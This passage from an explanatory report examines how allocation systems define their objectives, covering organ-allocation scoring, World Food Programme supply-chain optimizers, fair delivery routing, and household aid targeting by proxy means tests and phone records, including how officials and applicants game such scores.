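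HRSA's correlation only weakly supports the change. Out-of-sequence placement of kidneys had also risen sharply, although kidneys had no composite score, so something other than the lung score was leading staff to skip lists. The likely harm is also uncertain. In the 2021 simulations, raising the weight on distance from 10% to 15% increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269 and cut the median journey from 353 to 283 nautical miles. But those simulations took the extra weight only from urgency and survival, and they used the earlier distance formula. RT Magazine reports that a newer study in the journal *CHEST* modelled the 2026 change and found that it would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. Patients with blood type O were among those who would lose priority.

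The change has some defenders. One employee of an OPTN member institution first objected and then partly changed position in a public comment, arguing that a larger weight on distance could reduce hospitals' incentive to list patients and keep them in an extremely urgent condition. If so, a short-term rise in deaths might be followed by longer survival overall. Hospitals' response to the heart rule makes this plausible, but OPTN would need data on patients' condition before listing to test it.

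### Kidneys: stating goals and searching for weights

OPTN began the same process for deceased donors' kidneys, with a public exercise in 2021 and simulations of the resulting weights in 2022. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes how the Kidney Committee then changed its method. The committee wrote down the results it wanted for each of ten attributes, and researchers at MIT used software to search for weights that would balance those results.

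Some of the goals described outcomes, such as equal access for patients with different levels of sensitization. Others were defined only as priority "similar to current policy", so success for the new policy partly meant matching the old one. The goals also conflicted. The committee wanted to equalize access across all levels of CPRA and also to maximize it for patients at 99.9% or above. It wanted kidneys to travel less, but would accept longer distances for children and highly sensitized patients. Software can show how much of one goal a policy must give up to gain more of another, but people still have to decide which tradeoff to accept.

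In September 2023, OPTN's board added new goals, including fewer unused kidneys and fewer out-of-sequence placements. The simulator then needed to predict which kidneys hospitals would refuse. By late 2024, analysts had a model that reproduced the main patterns of refusal, but none that reliably predicted how long kidneys would spend on ice.

OPTN paused the project in July 2025. When the Kidney Committee reviewed its work that November, OPTN (2025) still listed the project as paused and gave priority to smaller changes, such as updating patient education. It is unclear whether work on the score has resumed.

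### Should people choose ends or attributes?

In their 2026 paper on heart allocation, Anagnostides and colleagues criticize OPTN's use of AHP, partly because respondents have a stake in the result. They say people at a small rural hospital would gain from sharing organs over longer distances, while those at an urban hospital would lose. Patients and their relatives have a reason to favour whatever attributes the patient has. A better voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, any rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

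Some responses to the lung survey suggest such interests, but there is no proof that they distorted the result. Staff at organ procurement organizations, who place organs, gave more weight to efficient placement than any other group did. Yet they also ranked past living donors first, which had no obvious benefit for them. One respondent favoured children partly because their better survival would help hospitals' performance ratings. In a survey this small, a few strategic answers could affect the results, particularly in the smallest groups.

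Another objection to AHP is that participants must compare attributes "all else being equal", although attributes are correlated in real patients. Children tend to be short, for example, so a child can earn points for both age and height. Someone who wants to give children a certain advantage would need to know about this overlap before choosing a weight for either attribute. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 15 for six attributes to 45 for ten, unless the designer groups the attributes.

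They mainly propose asking people about ends and leaving the means to software. Whether a society should value total years of life more than equal access is an ethical question. The number of points a blood type should earn to achieve that balance depends on who will join the list, which organs will arrive and which ones hospitals will refuse. Dickerson and Sandholm had made the same division in FutureMatch. In a 2025 survey on heart allocation, respondents gave past living donors a weight of 13.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, but that a positive weight could also encourage more people to donate. If respondents wanted more donors, asking about that goal would let researchers test whether the points achieve it.

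There is also a good case for asking people about concrete patients. Freedman and colleagues point out that anyone building a system on a general moral theory must first choose one, although ethicists disagree about which is right. Such theories can also be too vague to apply, and even a seemingly harmless rule like "minimize harm" can have disastrous results when a computer follows it literally. People who can't state a theory may still recognize an unacceptable choice between two patients. Their reaction can expose a mistake in the stated goal, as when the UK's liver score ranked older patients with mild disease above younger ones with severe disease.

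Published weights are also easier to check than the output of an optimizer. The groups that opposed the 2026 lung change could see which attributes had lost points, and patients could work out how the change affected them. If software had instead learned a new ranking from a revised goal, critics would have needed the model and the data to check it. Anagnostides and colleagues reply that transplant professionals accepted kidney-exchange algorithms whose details they could not follow, because the algorithms arranged more transplants. But OPTN still publishes the points that the algorithm adds up in those exchanges.

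Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking people to compare the predicted results of whole policies. For example, the lung simulations predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list and a median journey of 353 nautical miles when distance made up 10% of the score, and 280 deaths and 236 nautical miles when it made up 20%. A respondent can weigh 20 additional deaths against shorter journeys without knowing how changing the weight produces those results, and can then look at individual patients whose places on the list would change.

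## What humanitarian supply-chain optimizers are told to maximize

Relief agencies also have to weigh need against distance, but for whole districts at a time. They decide which food to buy, which ports and roads to use, and which areas go without when there is not enough. The largest, the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP), plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, for $12.15 billion, according to allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026), which reprints the agency's own text. AllAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026) reports that about 266 million people faced acute hunger in 2025, 39 million of them at emergency levels or worse. Even if donors fund the whole plan, it will reach at most about a third of the 266 million. WFP says it must prioritize the people facing the most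 severe hunger.

The shortage is worse in Somalia, where six million people face crisis levels of hunger and WFP can reach one in ten, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). In August 2026 the country office needed another $192 million to reach everyone until January 2027. If it spread food for 600,000 people evenly over six million, each person would get a tenth of a ration, so someone has to choose which communities come first.

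### Optimus: the cheapest adequate ration

WFP's best-documented optimizer, Optimus, does not make that choice. Peters, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, explain how it works. Users enter how many people each place will feed each month. The program then chooses the ration, meaning the grams of each food per person per day, together with the suppliers and routes. It minimizes

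total cost = purchase + transport + storage + handling + other direct costs.

The main constraints are:

- The food reaching each delivery point must equal people × feeding days × daily ration. For 10,000 people, 30 days and 400 grams of cereal a day, that is 120 tons.
- The ration must supply the required nutrients, apart from any shortfall the user allows.
- What leaves a port or warehouse must match what arrived or was already in stock.
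- Purchases, transport and handling must stay within capacity.

The program counts every cost up to the delivery point, so its choices can differ from those of a planner who compares purchase prices. In Nigeria, sorghum cost $0.36 a kilogram to buy and wheat $0.24, but the total cost of getting either to recipients was about the same. Sorghum came out as the more cost-effective source of nutrients.

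The early versions also proposed rations that met the nutritional targets at the lowest cost but that nobody would want to eat, such as half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil a day. The developers interviewed nutritionists, who had been following "unwritten rules" about what makes a sensible ration, and turned these rules into minimum and maximum amounts for each food group.

Peters and colleagues give two reasons for minimizing cost. First, a lower cost per person lets WFP feed more people with the same money. Second, earlier versions of the model, which let users maximize other measures such as nutrition, took 3 to 20 times as long to solve. Users now set targets for those measures instead. For example, they can ask for the cheapest plan that meets all nutritional needs, with 30% of the food bought locally and delivery within three months.

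The targets also rely on proxies. The nutrition score averages the percentage of the requirement met for each of 11 nutrients, capping each at 100%. A ration with no vitamin C and enough of everything else would score 91%. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the score can hide a missing nutrient, and they separately limit shortfalls of energy, protein and fat to 10%.

### Thinner rations or fewer people

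Optimus assumes that everyone on the list gets food, since feeding only those who are easy to reach would be unethical. It also gives people of the same type, such as nursing mothers, the same ration wherever they live. When money runs short, WFP typically prefers a less nutritious ration for everybody to full rations for fewer people.

In Yemen, where WFP was trying to double the number of people it fed, Optimus showed managers how feeding more people would affect spending and nutrition. The existing ration fed four million people for $55 million a month, and extending it to five million would have cost $70 million. A different ration could feed five million for the same $55 million, but it supplied only 80% of the energy requirement and scored 90% on nutrition. The program computed these options, and managers had to choose between them. It could not easily have optimized the headcount and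 the ration together, because the food needed is the headcount multiplied by the ration and the model handles only linear relationships.

The sacrifice was smaller in Iraq, where changing the foods in a family parcel cut its monthly cost per person from $13.13 to $11.54 and reduced its energy content by only three kilocalories a day. Peters and colleagues put the savings over 2016 and 2017 at more than $25 million. The comparison is convincing evidence that the old parcel was needlessly expensive, but weaker evidence about health, because it measures what was in the parcel and not how the food affected the people who ate it.

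Unlike the thin-ration rule, the 2027 plan cuts the number of people served and concentrates on the hungriest. The two policies can be consistent, because cutting everyone's ration by a tenth may do little harm, while cutting it by nine-tenths would leave everyone hungry. At some point between the two, an agency has to stop reducing rations and start dropping people, but Optimus has no rule for when. It also optimizes one group's ration at a time, without weighing one type of recipient against another, because, according to Peters and colleagues, priorities across groups are difficult to quantify.

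### Global plans, truck routes and forecasts

WFP had used Optimus in 44 operations by April 2025. A newer tool, SCOUT, works on a larger scale, planning where to buy and store food and how to move it as far as the recipient countries. WFP says SCOUT takes account of prices, transport costs, delivery times and access restrictions, and that it saved $6.2 million in 18 months and could eventually save up to $25 million a year. That would be about 0.2% of the 2027 budget.

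Besides saving money, SCOUT lets WFP replan quickly, which the agency credits with preventing a month's interruption in nutrition programs for 270,000 people in 2023. But WFP's descriptions of SCOUT don't include a formula for its objective. This matters more for SCOUT than for a routing program because SCOUT helps decide where to send food. If two countries run short of food at the same time, a plan that minimizes cost may send a ship to a different port than a plan that minimizes hunger would.

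Within countries, WFP has piloted Route The Meals, a program that chooses warehouse sites and truck routes. WFP reports that the program reduced travel distance for school meals in Haiti by 24%. Minimizing distance is reasonable when every school will get its meals anyway, but it would be a poor objective for choosing which schools to supply, because it would put remote schools last.

HungerMap Live, the forecasting tool WFP uses in Somalia, combines data on rainfall, prices, conflict and nutrition to estimate where people are hungry and where conditions will worsen. A new version released in April 2026 added predictive features. The Somalia office used the platform to identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children.

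Staff must still decide how to allocate aid once they have a forecast. Suppose it shows 50,000 people at emergency levels in a remote district and 90,000 at the less severe crisis level near a port. Staff must weigh the greater severity in the first district against the larger number of people near the port and the cost of the journey. In Somalia, staff combine the forecasts with assessments on the ground, and allAfrica quotes Simon Renk, who heads WFP's analysis there, as saying the tool "helps us to prioritise with stronger evidence". Burhakaba is one success, but judging the forecasts would also require knowing how often they flagged the wrong district or missed one in trouble.

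### Counting the wait

Researchers have proposed objectives that put more of these judgments into the formula, including the number of people reached, the speed of delivery, the evenness of the result, and *deprivation cost*, which José Holguín-Veras and co-authors put forward in 2013. Deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering people endure while they lack something they need. It rises faster the longer they wait, so the fifth day without food adds more to the total than the second day. The planner minimizes the sum of deprivation and logistics costs.

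Suppose one truck can supply one village today and another tomorrow. Village A has 1,000 people who ran out of food a day ago, and village B has 400 who ran out four days ago. The truck returns to its depot between trips, so both orders cost the same and reach the same number of people. Minimizing cost or maximizing coverage therefore doesn't determine which village goes first. The table compares other objectives, where t is the number of days each person has been without food when the delivery arrives.

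| What the planner minimizes | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total days waited | 3,000 | 3,600 | A first |
| Longest wait | 5 days | 4 days | B first |
| Deprivation cost of t² per person | 11,000 | 10,400 | B first |
| Deprivation cost of t^1.5 per person | 5,472 | 6,028 | A first |

Under the t² curve, delaying B by a day raises each person's penalty from 16 to 25, which adds 3,600 across 400 people. Delaying A adds only 3,000, so the plan serves B first. With the gentler curve, it again serves A first because A has more people. Raising the exponent acts much like raising α in alpha-fairness, shifting the plan from minimizing the total towards protecting the worst-off, and the exponent is just as hard to choose.

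If each unit of deprivation cost is worth a dollar, an agency can also use the t² curve to set a budget. Supplying both villages today would lower the total by 3,000, to 7,400, so a second truck would be worth hiring for less than $3,000. If the agency set the dollar value by asking people what they would pay to avoid the wait, it would have to correct for income, because people with little money can't offer much, however hungry they are.

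In 2014, Erica Gralla, Jarrod Goentzel and Charles Fine asked experienced humanitarian logisticians to choose between hypothetical delivery plans. The logisticians gave the most weight to the amount of aid delivered and the least to cost. They favoured vulnerable communities and critical supplies, but not exclusively. This suggests a weighted total of goals rather than a strict ranking.

Optimus conflicts with these preferences less than it first appears to. It minimizes cost, which the experts cared about least, but full delivery is a constraint, so the program can't save money by leaving people out. Its users also mostly plan long-running operations month by month, with food always on its way. Deprivation cost matters more in the first days after an earthquake or flood, when the order of deliveries determines who waits.

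### Fairness on a delivery route

In *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026) study a driver who leaves with a fixed load of food, learns each site's demand on arrival and cannot take back food already delivered. They measure each site's *fill rate*, the percentage of its demand that it receives, and treat the gap between the best- and worst-served sites as unfairness.

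That gap can be measured over the short term or the long term. The short-term measure averages the weekly gaps, while the long-term measure compares the pantries' averages over time. If two pantries take turns getting 100% and 60% of their weekly demand, the short-term gap is 40 points, but the long-term gap is zero because both average 80%.

Gao and colleagues then compare two variants of the max-min objective. The first, Ex-Post, maximizes the expected value of the lowest fill rate on the whole route. The second, Forward, balances the current stop's fill rate against the expected fill rates of the remaining stops, regardless of how earlier stops fared. Under Ex-Post, the driver holds back more food in case a later stop has high demand, which tends to leave later stops with lower fill rates on average.

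The simulations covered 7,776 cases. When about 95% of the load reached recipients, Ex-Post was about 3% better on short-term fairness and Forward was about 5% better on long-term fairness. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend Ex-Post for one-off disaster relief and Forward for regular food bank rounds, where a pantry that does badly one week can do better the next.

A better score on either objective does not reliably mean a smaller gap. As the load grew from 10% to 60% of expected demand, both scores improved but the gap widened, reaching 25% in the short term and 7% in the long term. This is partly a flaw in the gap as a measure, because the gap is also small when a truck is almost empty and every site gets close to nothing. A planner told only to minimize the gap could reduce it to zero by delivering no food.

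The order of the stops mattered more than how the driver divided the load. Better routes narrowed the gaps by up to 10%, whereas dividing the load better along a bad route barely helped. Suppose a truck carries 80 parcels. The first village always needs 50, and the second is equally likely to need 20 or 80. At each stop, the driver divides the load between that village and the remaining stops, in proportion to the village's demand and the expected demand still to come.

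| Order | Second village needs | Fill rate, steady village | Fill rate, uncertain village | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady village first | 20 | 80% | 100% | 60 |
| Steady village first | 80 | 80% | 50% | 80 |
| Uncertain village first | 20 | 100% | 100% | 70 |
| Uncertain village first | 80 | 62% | 62% | 80 |

Going to the uncertain village first removes the gap and delivers more food on average, because the driver learns the total demand before giving anything away. Gao and colleagues prove that a site with fully predictable demand should come last under this way of dividing the load. They also prove that, under narrower conditions, the driver should visit sites in decreasing order of how much demand varies relative to its average. Their model leaves out driving distance and the harm of waiting, so an agency would have to weigh the benefit of this order against a longer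 route or a village that has already gone days without food.

### False headcounts and disputed hunger

Optimus uses the number of people in each place as a fixed input, and Gao and colleagues assume the driver sees each site's true demand. If local officials supply these numbers, they can get more food for their districts by inflating them. Suppose two districts have 100,000 people each and the agency can afford 160,000 full rations. With honest counts, everyone gets 80% of a ration. If one district reports 150,000 people, the ration per reported person falls to 64%. People in the honest district get 64%, while the other district receives enough for 96% per actual person. Under the equal-ration rule, which WFP uses for fairness, one district's exaggeration therefore reduces the other's rations.

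Errors in refugee counts can be large. When Uganda's government and the UN refugee agency checked refugees' identities biometrically in 2018, they found about 300,000 fewer people than the 1.4 million on record. Fraud may not explain the whole gap, since people also move away or register twice by mistake.

Governments can have the opposite motive when a high figure would embarrass them. Agencies grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale in which phase 3 is crisis, phase 4 emergency and phase 5 catastrophe or famine. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation in the system, calling its reports unreliable, just before the IPC's review committee reported that famine had spread. An optimizer that put severity first would rely on a classification that one party to the war rejected. IPC analysts still assess the country, and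 allAfrica cites their finding that nearly 19.5 million Sudanese faced crisis levels of hunger or worse between February and May 2026.

Data that local officials do not control, such as rainfall and market prices, make exaggeration harder, much as Feeding America's use of population statistics did for food banks. Exaggeration is still possible because a forecast that 40% of a district is hungry has to be multiplied by the district's population, which officials may be able to overstate.

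### Food that leaves the planned route

Even with correct figures, food can disappear after the optimizer has counted it as delivered. The network modeled in Optimus ends where WFP hands food to local partner organizations, which take it to villages, schools and hospitals. Suppose one route costs $1,000 per ton and loses 2% of the food to theft after the handover, while another costs $900 and loses 20%. The optimizer would choose the second, even though it costs $1,125 per ton that people eat, compared with $1,020 for the first.

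Diversion can lead donors to suspend aid to an entire country. In June 2023 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) suspended food aid to all of Ethiopia after finding what it described as a widespread and coordinated campaign to divert it. WFP also suspended its distributions there. Both had already paused food aid to the northern region of Tigray. Ethiopia's government disputed the suggestion that it was chiefly responsible.

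Deliveries resumed in stages later that year under new controls. The agencies reduced local officials' role in choosing recipients and handling food, registered recipients digitally and tracked shipments more closely. USAID's nationwide resumption was initially a one-year trial. These changes dealt with who supplied the data and who held the food, problems that adjusting a cost-minimizing objective could not have fixed. The suspension was a blunt penalty because it fell first on people who had no part in the theft, whereas a fine for an unjustified heart pump falls on the hospital that used it.

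WFP has since expanded its digital systems elsewhere. In Gaza, two million people registered through an online portal in 2025. In Ukraine, Syria and Palestine, 159 organizations share a record of the aid each person has received. WFP Innovation Accelerator's *2025 Highlights* presents this as a way to avoid unintended overlaps. WFP says the system has saved $288 million since 2022, more than $270 million of it in Ukraine. That is far more than SCOUT has saved, although the figure measures duplicate aid avoided rather than theft prevented. A registry can show that a person exists and has not already received aid, but it doesn't show how hungry that person is.

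## How household aid scores define need, and how they are manipulated

Cash and food aid increasingly goes to households selected by a formula. *A very poor means test?* (Gazeaud, 2020) reports that the number of developing countries with such programs rose from 72 to 149 in two decades. Many of the poorest people in these countries farm or work informally, so officials have no payslips or tax returns to check. Instead, they use a *proxy means test*, which predicts each household's consumption from traits that are easy to observe, such as its roof or the number of children. Households whose predicted consumption falls below a cut-off receive aid.

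### Predicting consumption

To build the test, staff survey a sample of households in detail and fit a formula, usually of the form

log(consumption per person) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each x is a trait and each β is the number that best fits the sample. For everyone else, an interviewer records only the traits.

Because the formula uses logarithms, each trait multiplies the predicted consumption. Suppose the prediction starts at $1.20 a day, a metal roof multiplies it by 1.5, and households predicted to live on less than $1.30 get aid. Amina lives on $1.00 a day, but her husband put up a metal roof before he died, so her predicted consumption is $1.80 and she gets no aid. Joseph lives on $1.50, but he has a thatched roof, so his predicted consumption is $1.20 and he gets aid. Refusing Amina is an *exclusion error*, and paying Joseph is an *inclusion error*.

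Exclusion errors are common. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A Poor Means Test?*, assessed several versions of the test on data from nine African countries. The standard version screened out many people who were not poor, but it also excluded many who were. With a budget that could have ended poverty if officials had known everyone's consumption, none of the methods cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. A flat payment to everyone, or a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much. Gazeaud adds that the consumption surveys behind these formulas can contain systematic errors. If large families tend to forget more of what they ate, for example, the formula will make them look poorer than they are.

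Better data would correct both mistakes in the example, and Amina would get the grant. But suppose the grant would raise her consumption from $1.00 to $1.20, while Joseph would spend it on stock for his market stall and raise his consumption from $1.50 to $2.00.

| Objective | Score if Amina gets the grant | Score if Joseph gets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 2.70 | 3.00 | Joseph |
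| Nash product | 1.80 | 2.00 | Joseph |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 2 | −1.50 | −1.50 | Tie |
| Max-min | 1.20 | 1.00 | Amina |

Every number in the table is exact, yet the objectives still lead to different choices. A more accurate prediction of consumption identifies the poorer household, but it doesn't determine which household to help.

### Phone records in Togo

During the pandemic shutdowns of 2020, Togo's government started Novissi, an emergency cash program that paid people through their phones. After a pilot around the capital, the government wanted to extend the program to the poorest 100 of the country's 397 cantons, or small administrative districts. With the charity GiveDirectly, it paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

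Emily Aiken and co-authors, who published their evaluation in 2022, used machine learning to choose recipients within those cantons. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes the model as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used applicants' past phone records. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that such records typically include whom a person called, when, for how long and near which tower. The model predicted daily consumption, so Novissi defined need much as a proxy means test does and differed only in the evidence it used to estimate it.

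*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the results for rural areas. The phone model had an AUC of 0.70, which means it would rank a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one 70% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.50. Choosing recipients by prefecture scored 0.64, and choosing them by canton, a smaller district, scored 0.59. The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic rules, so if a geographic rule missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss about 40 to 48. Its accuracy also varied by region.

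Some people were excluded before the model scored anyone. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) notes that people without access to a mobile phone could not receive payments. Applicants also had to give a voter ID number. If several relatives share a phone, its records mix their habits, so the score does not exactly describe any of them.

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested how well phone records and household surveys could identify families in Afghanistan that a government program had already selected as ultra-poor. *Poverty Mapping* reports scores of 0.68 for phone records, 0.73 for an index of household assets and 0.71 for measured consumption. An agency that has time to ask about assets should therefore probably do so. Consumption scored only 0.71 even though it was measured directly rather than predicted from proxies, so officials and economists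 evidently meant different things by "ultra-poor". Agencies have since also used phone records to target aid in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where speed may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### The poorest, or those who would gain most

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines the choice between Amina and Joseph, using data from a GiveDirectly program in 653 villages in Siaya County, Kenya. GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. That was three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. Interviewers surveyed recipients and similar households in the other villages 9 to 31 months after payments were due to begin.

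The researchers used data on 4,749 eligible households, including 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests. They used machine learning to predict from these traits how poor each household would be without the grant and how much it would gain from it. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, they classified each household with a model fitted only to other households. They then compared the poorest half with the half that had the largest predicted gains.

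| Outcome | Share of the poorest half also in the largest-gain half | Poorest half's level per person, against the largest-gain half | Extra gain in the largest-gain half | Chance of such results if everyone gained equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 26% | 45% lower | 64% | under 1% |
| Assets | 26% | 84% lower | 22% | 53% |
| Income | 45% | 47% lower | 19% | 38% |

If the two halves were unrelated, they would overlap by 50%. For consumption and assets they overlap by only about a quarter, so a program that picks the poorest mostly misses the households predicted to gain most. The differences in the last column for assets and income could easily have arisen by chance, which weakens this finding. Even for consumption, the researchers' preferred 95% range for the difference in gains between the two halves includes zero. If everyone gained the same amount, helping the poorest would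 be the best policy under any objective that favours them at all.

To find out how much concern for the poor would justify choosing the poorest half, they scored each person's consumption y as

W(y) = (1 − e^(−ay)) / a,

where a larger a means a stronger preference for the poor. Near a = 0 the formula is the plain total. The poorest half becomes the better choice only when a reaches about 0.010 to 0.012. At 0.012, an extra dollar counts about 70% less for someone who has $100 more. A person with preferences that strong would accept $36 to $38 for certain instead of a coin toss for $100. Laboratory experiments in Nairobi put people's actual value near 0.001, at which they would want $49. The published version (Haushofer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that choosing recipients only by poverty requires "extremely redistributive" preferences.

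The comparison with gambling is open to challenge because it measures how people treat their own money. Someone might take the coin toss and still think a hungrier neighbour should come first. Haushofer and colleagues accept that a planner may care more about inequality than the experiments imply. They also show that the planner can choose a mix of the two halves. Even at a = 0.015, the best half of households to help would include many from outside the poorest half (64% of those chosen by consumption and 41% of those chosen by income).

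Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households consumed more per person and gained more from the same grant, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Widows and households with few working-age adults seemed to gain less, so picking recipients by gain could deepen existing inequalities. The outcome measured also matters. On an index of problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the largest-gain half. The researchers argue that the index understates gains in large households, where the same grant has to feed more people. Total food consumption rose about twice as much in the largest-gain half as in the poorest half.

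### Inferring weights from an existing program

Most programs don't publish a formula for welfare, but their choices imply one. Suppose a program gives two households equal priority, even though a grant would raise the first household's consumption by 30 units and the second's by only 20. If consumption is all that matters, the program values one unit of consumption for the second household as much as 1.5 units for the first.

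Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extend this reasoning to many traits and outcomes. They model a household's priority as

(weight on the household) × (value of its gains in consumption, health and schooling + a fixed value for receiving aid).

The method first uses a randomized trial to estimate what each type of household gains. Software then searches for the weights and values that make the program's actual ranking most likely.

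They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if they kept up school attendance and doctor visits. The government first introduced it in 320 of 506 villages, chosen at random, which let researchers measure how much households gained. An earlier version of the paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), found that PROGRESA's score ranked indigenous households 47% higher than similar non-indigenous households. But indigenous households also gained more from the program. After allowing for that, the researchers estimated that the score gave them 11.7% less weight than others. The 2025 version reports only that indigenous households got no extra weight and, if anything, got less.

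The method can also start from values and produce a ranking of households. A government that cared only about school attendance would have given priority to richer households, and one that cared only about consumption would have given it to indigenous ones. Officials who disagree about whom to help could use such results to find out whether they disagree about values or about who benefits.

PROGRESA staff classified households as poor or not by income, then fitted a formula that reproduced the classification from other traits. Nobody chose the 11.7% discount, so the inferred weights are the values that would justify the ranking, not evidence of what officials intended. If officials were mistaken about who gained, the method would treat their mistake as a preference. It also assigns no value to unmeasured effects, and it needs trial data on households that the program would normally reject.

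### Scores that moved in Colombia

A score is only as accurate as the answers used to calculate it. Colombia used a poverty index called Sisbén to decide who qualified for benefits such as health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found two kinds of abuse. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews around elections. Later, after the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the cut-off, with households bunched on the eligible side.

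Honest scoring would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, because poverty does not jump at the cut-off, so nearly as many households should score one point above it as one point below. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that officials were exchanging eligibility for votes. Officials may sometimes have lowered a score to correct a bad formula for someone like Amina, but mistakes in the formula would not explain why they lowered more scores in competitive districts.

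The officials who needed the formula to cheat already had it, so keeping it from the public would not have stopped them. A benefit that shrank gradually would have reduced the reward for gaming, as continuous scores do for organs.

### A rule that expects gaming

Designers can also allow for gaming when they fit the formula, as theorists of strategic classification have proposed. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in Kenya. In their model, a rule adds β points for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour becomes steadily more costly. A person whose cost parameter is c will change it by

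β / c.

Suppose a rule gives 2 points for each text message sent. A woman with c = 1 sends 2 extra messages and gains 4 points. Her neighbour is better with phones, so his c is 0.2, and he sends 10 extra messages and gains 20 points. If everyone had c = 1, the designer could subtract 4 points from every score without losing accuracy. The error arises because some people can game the rule more easily than others. A *strategy-robust* rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even if they predicted need well before anyone had a reason to change them.

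To measure how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, the team built a smartphone app that resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants. The app paid people at random for particular behaviours, such as making more calls. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. Changing how much call length varied was harder than changing the average length.

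The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners, and told some of them how the rule worked. The strategy-robust rules classified people more accurately than rules from LASSO, a standard method that doesn't account for gaming. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of the standard version by 23% and the robust version by 9.3%. Given the margin of error, the reduction for the robust version could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

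These participants were trying to look rich or clever rather than poor, and their weekly payments averaged roughly $5, about as much as a typical digital loan. A family competing for a year of aid might try harder. This kind of rule also relies on how hard it is for people to change their own behaviour. It would not have protected Sisbén, because an official who falsifies an interview can enter any answer almost equally easily.

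### Takaful and the right to an explanation

Jordan's cash program, Takaful, gives aid to more than 200,000 households with World Bank support. Its algorithm uses 57 indicators, including household size and whether a family owns a car, livestock or a business (Toh and Braunschweiger, *Jordan*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) criticizes the program for errors, discriminatory criteria and stereotypes about poverty. Associated Press (2023) gives the example of people who own modest businesses and miss out on aid. Human Rights Watch researcher Amos Toh told NPR that the algorithm leads to "very trivial distinctions between families" (Texas Public Radio, 2023).

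Jordan's National Aid Fund says its algorithm ranks households that meet basic criteria from poorest to richest, by estimated income and wealth. Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan* reports that money goes to the poorest as far as the budget allows. This explains why some poor families get nothing, but not why a particular family ranked below its neighbours. Individual complaints can prove that the formula misses people, but they can't prove that another rule with the same budget would miss fewer.

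Human Rights Watch wants Jordan and the World Bank to move towards universal payments. If Jordan's roughly 10 million citizens live in households of five, spreading the present budget over everyone would cut each payment to a tenth of its current size, so the proposal would need much more money. Brown and colleagues found that flat payments did nearly as well as targeting in Africa, which offers the proposal some support. But a flat payment wastes less where most people are poor, so those results may not carry over to Jordan.

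Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to game, but also makes errors harder to challenge. European data-protection law already requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, as Björkegren and colleagues note. A family refused aid should at least be able to see the facts recorded about it, so that it can correct a record of a car it sold years ago. This wouldn't show other applicants how to cheat. To challenge the formula itself, the family would need to know its weights. Publishing the weights is less risky for traits that an interviewer can check, such as a home's roof, than for answers that nobody verifies.

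Phone-based scores sharpen the conflict because the behaviours that are hardest to fake are often the hardest to justify. An agency could truthfully tell a woman that it refused her because the length of her calls varied too much, and she would still not know what that had to do with her poverty. Administrators can use the Kenyan figures to estimate the loss from openness, and a loss of 9% may be worth accepting if refused families can then find mistakes. An agency that keeps its weights secret can still publish how many households receive each score. In Colombia, publishing these counts would have exposed the break at the cut-off without revealing the formula.

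## AI systems that learn or write the objective

Proxy means tests and phone-based scores estimate how poor a household is, but officials choose the goal that the estimate serves. In some newer systems, a model supplies part of the goal. It may learn the weights from people's choices or write a scoring formula from a plain-language instruction. Researchers have also asked language models to judge allocations without a formula.

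### AllotNet's planning objective

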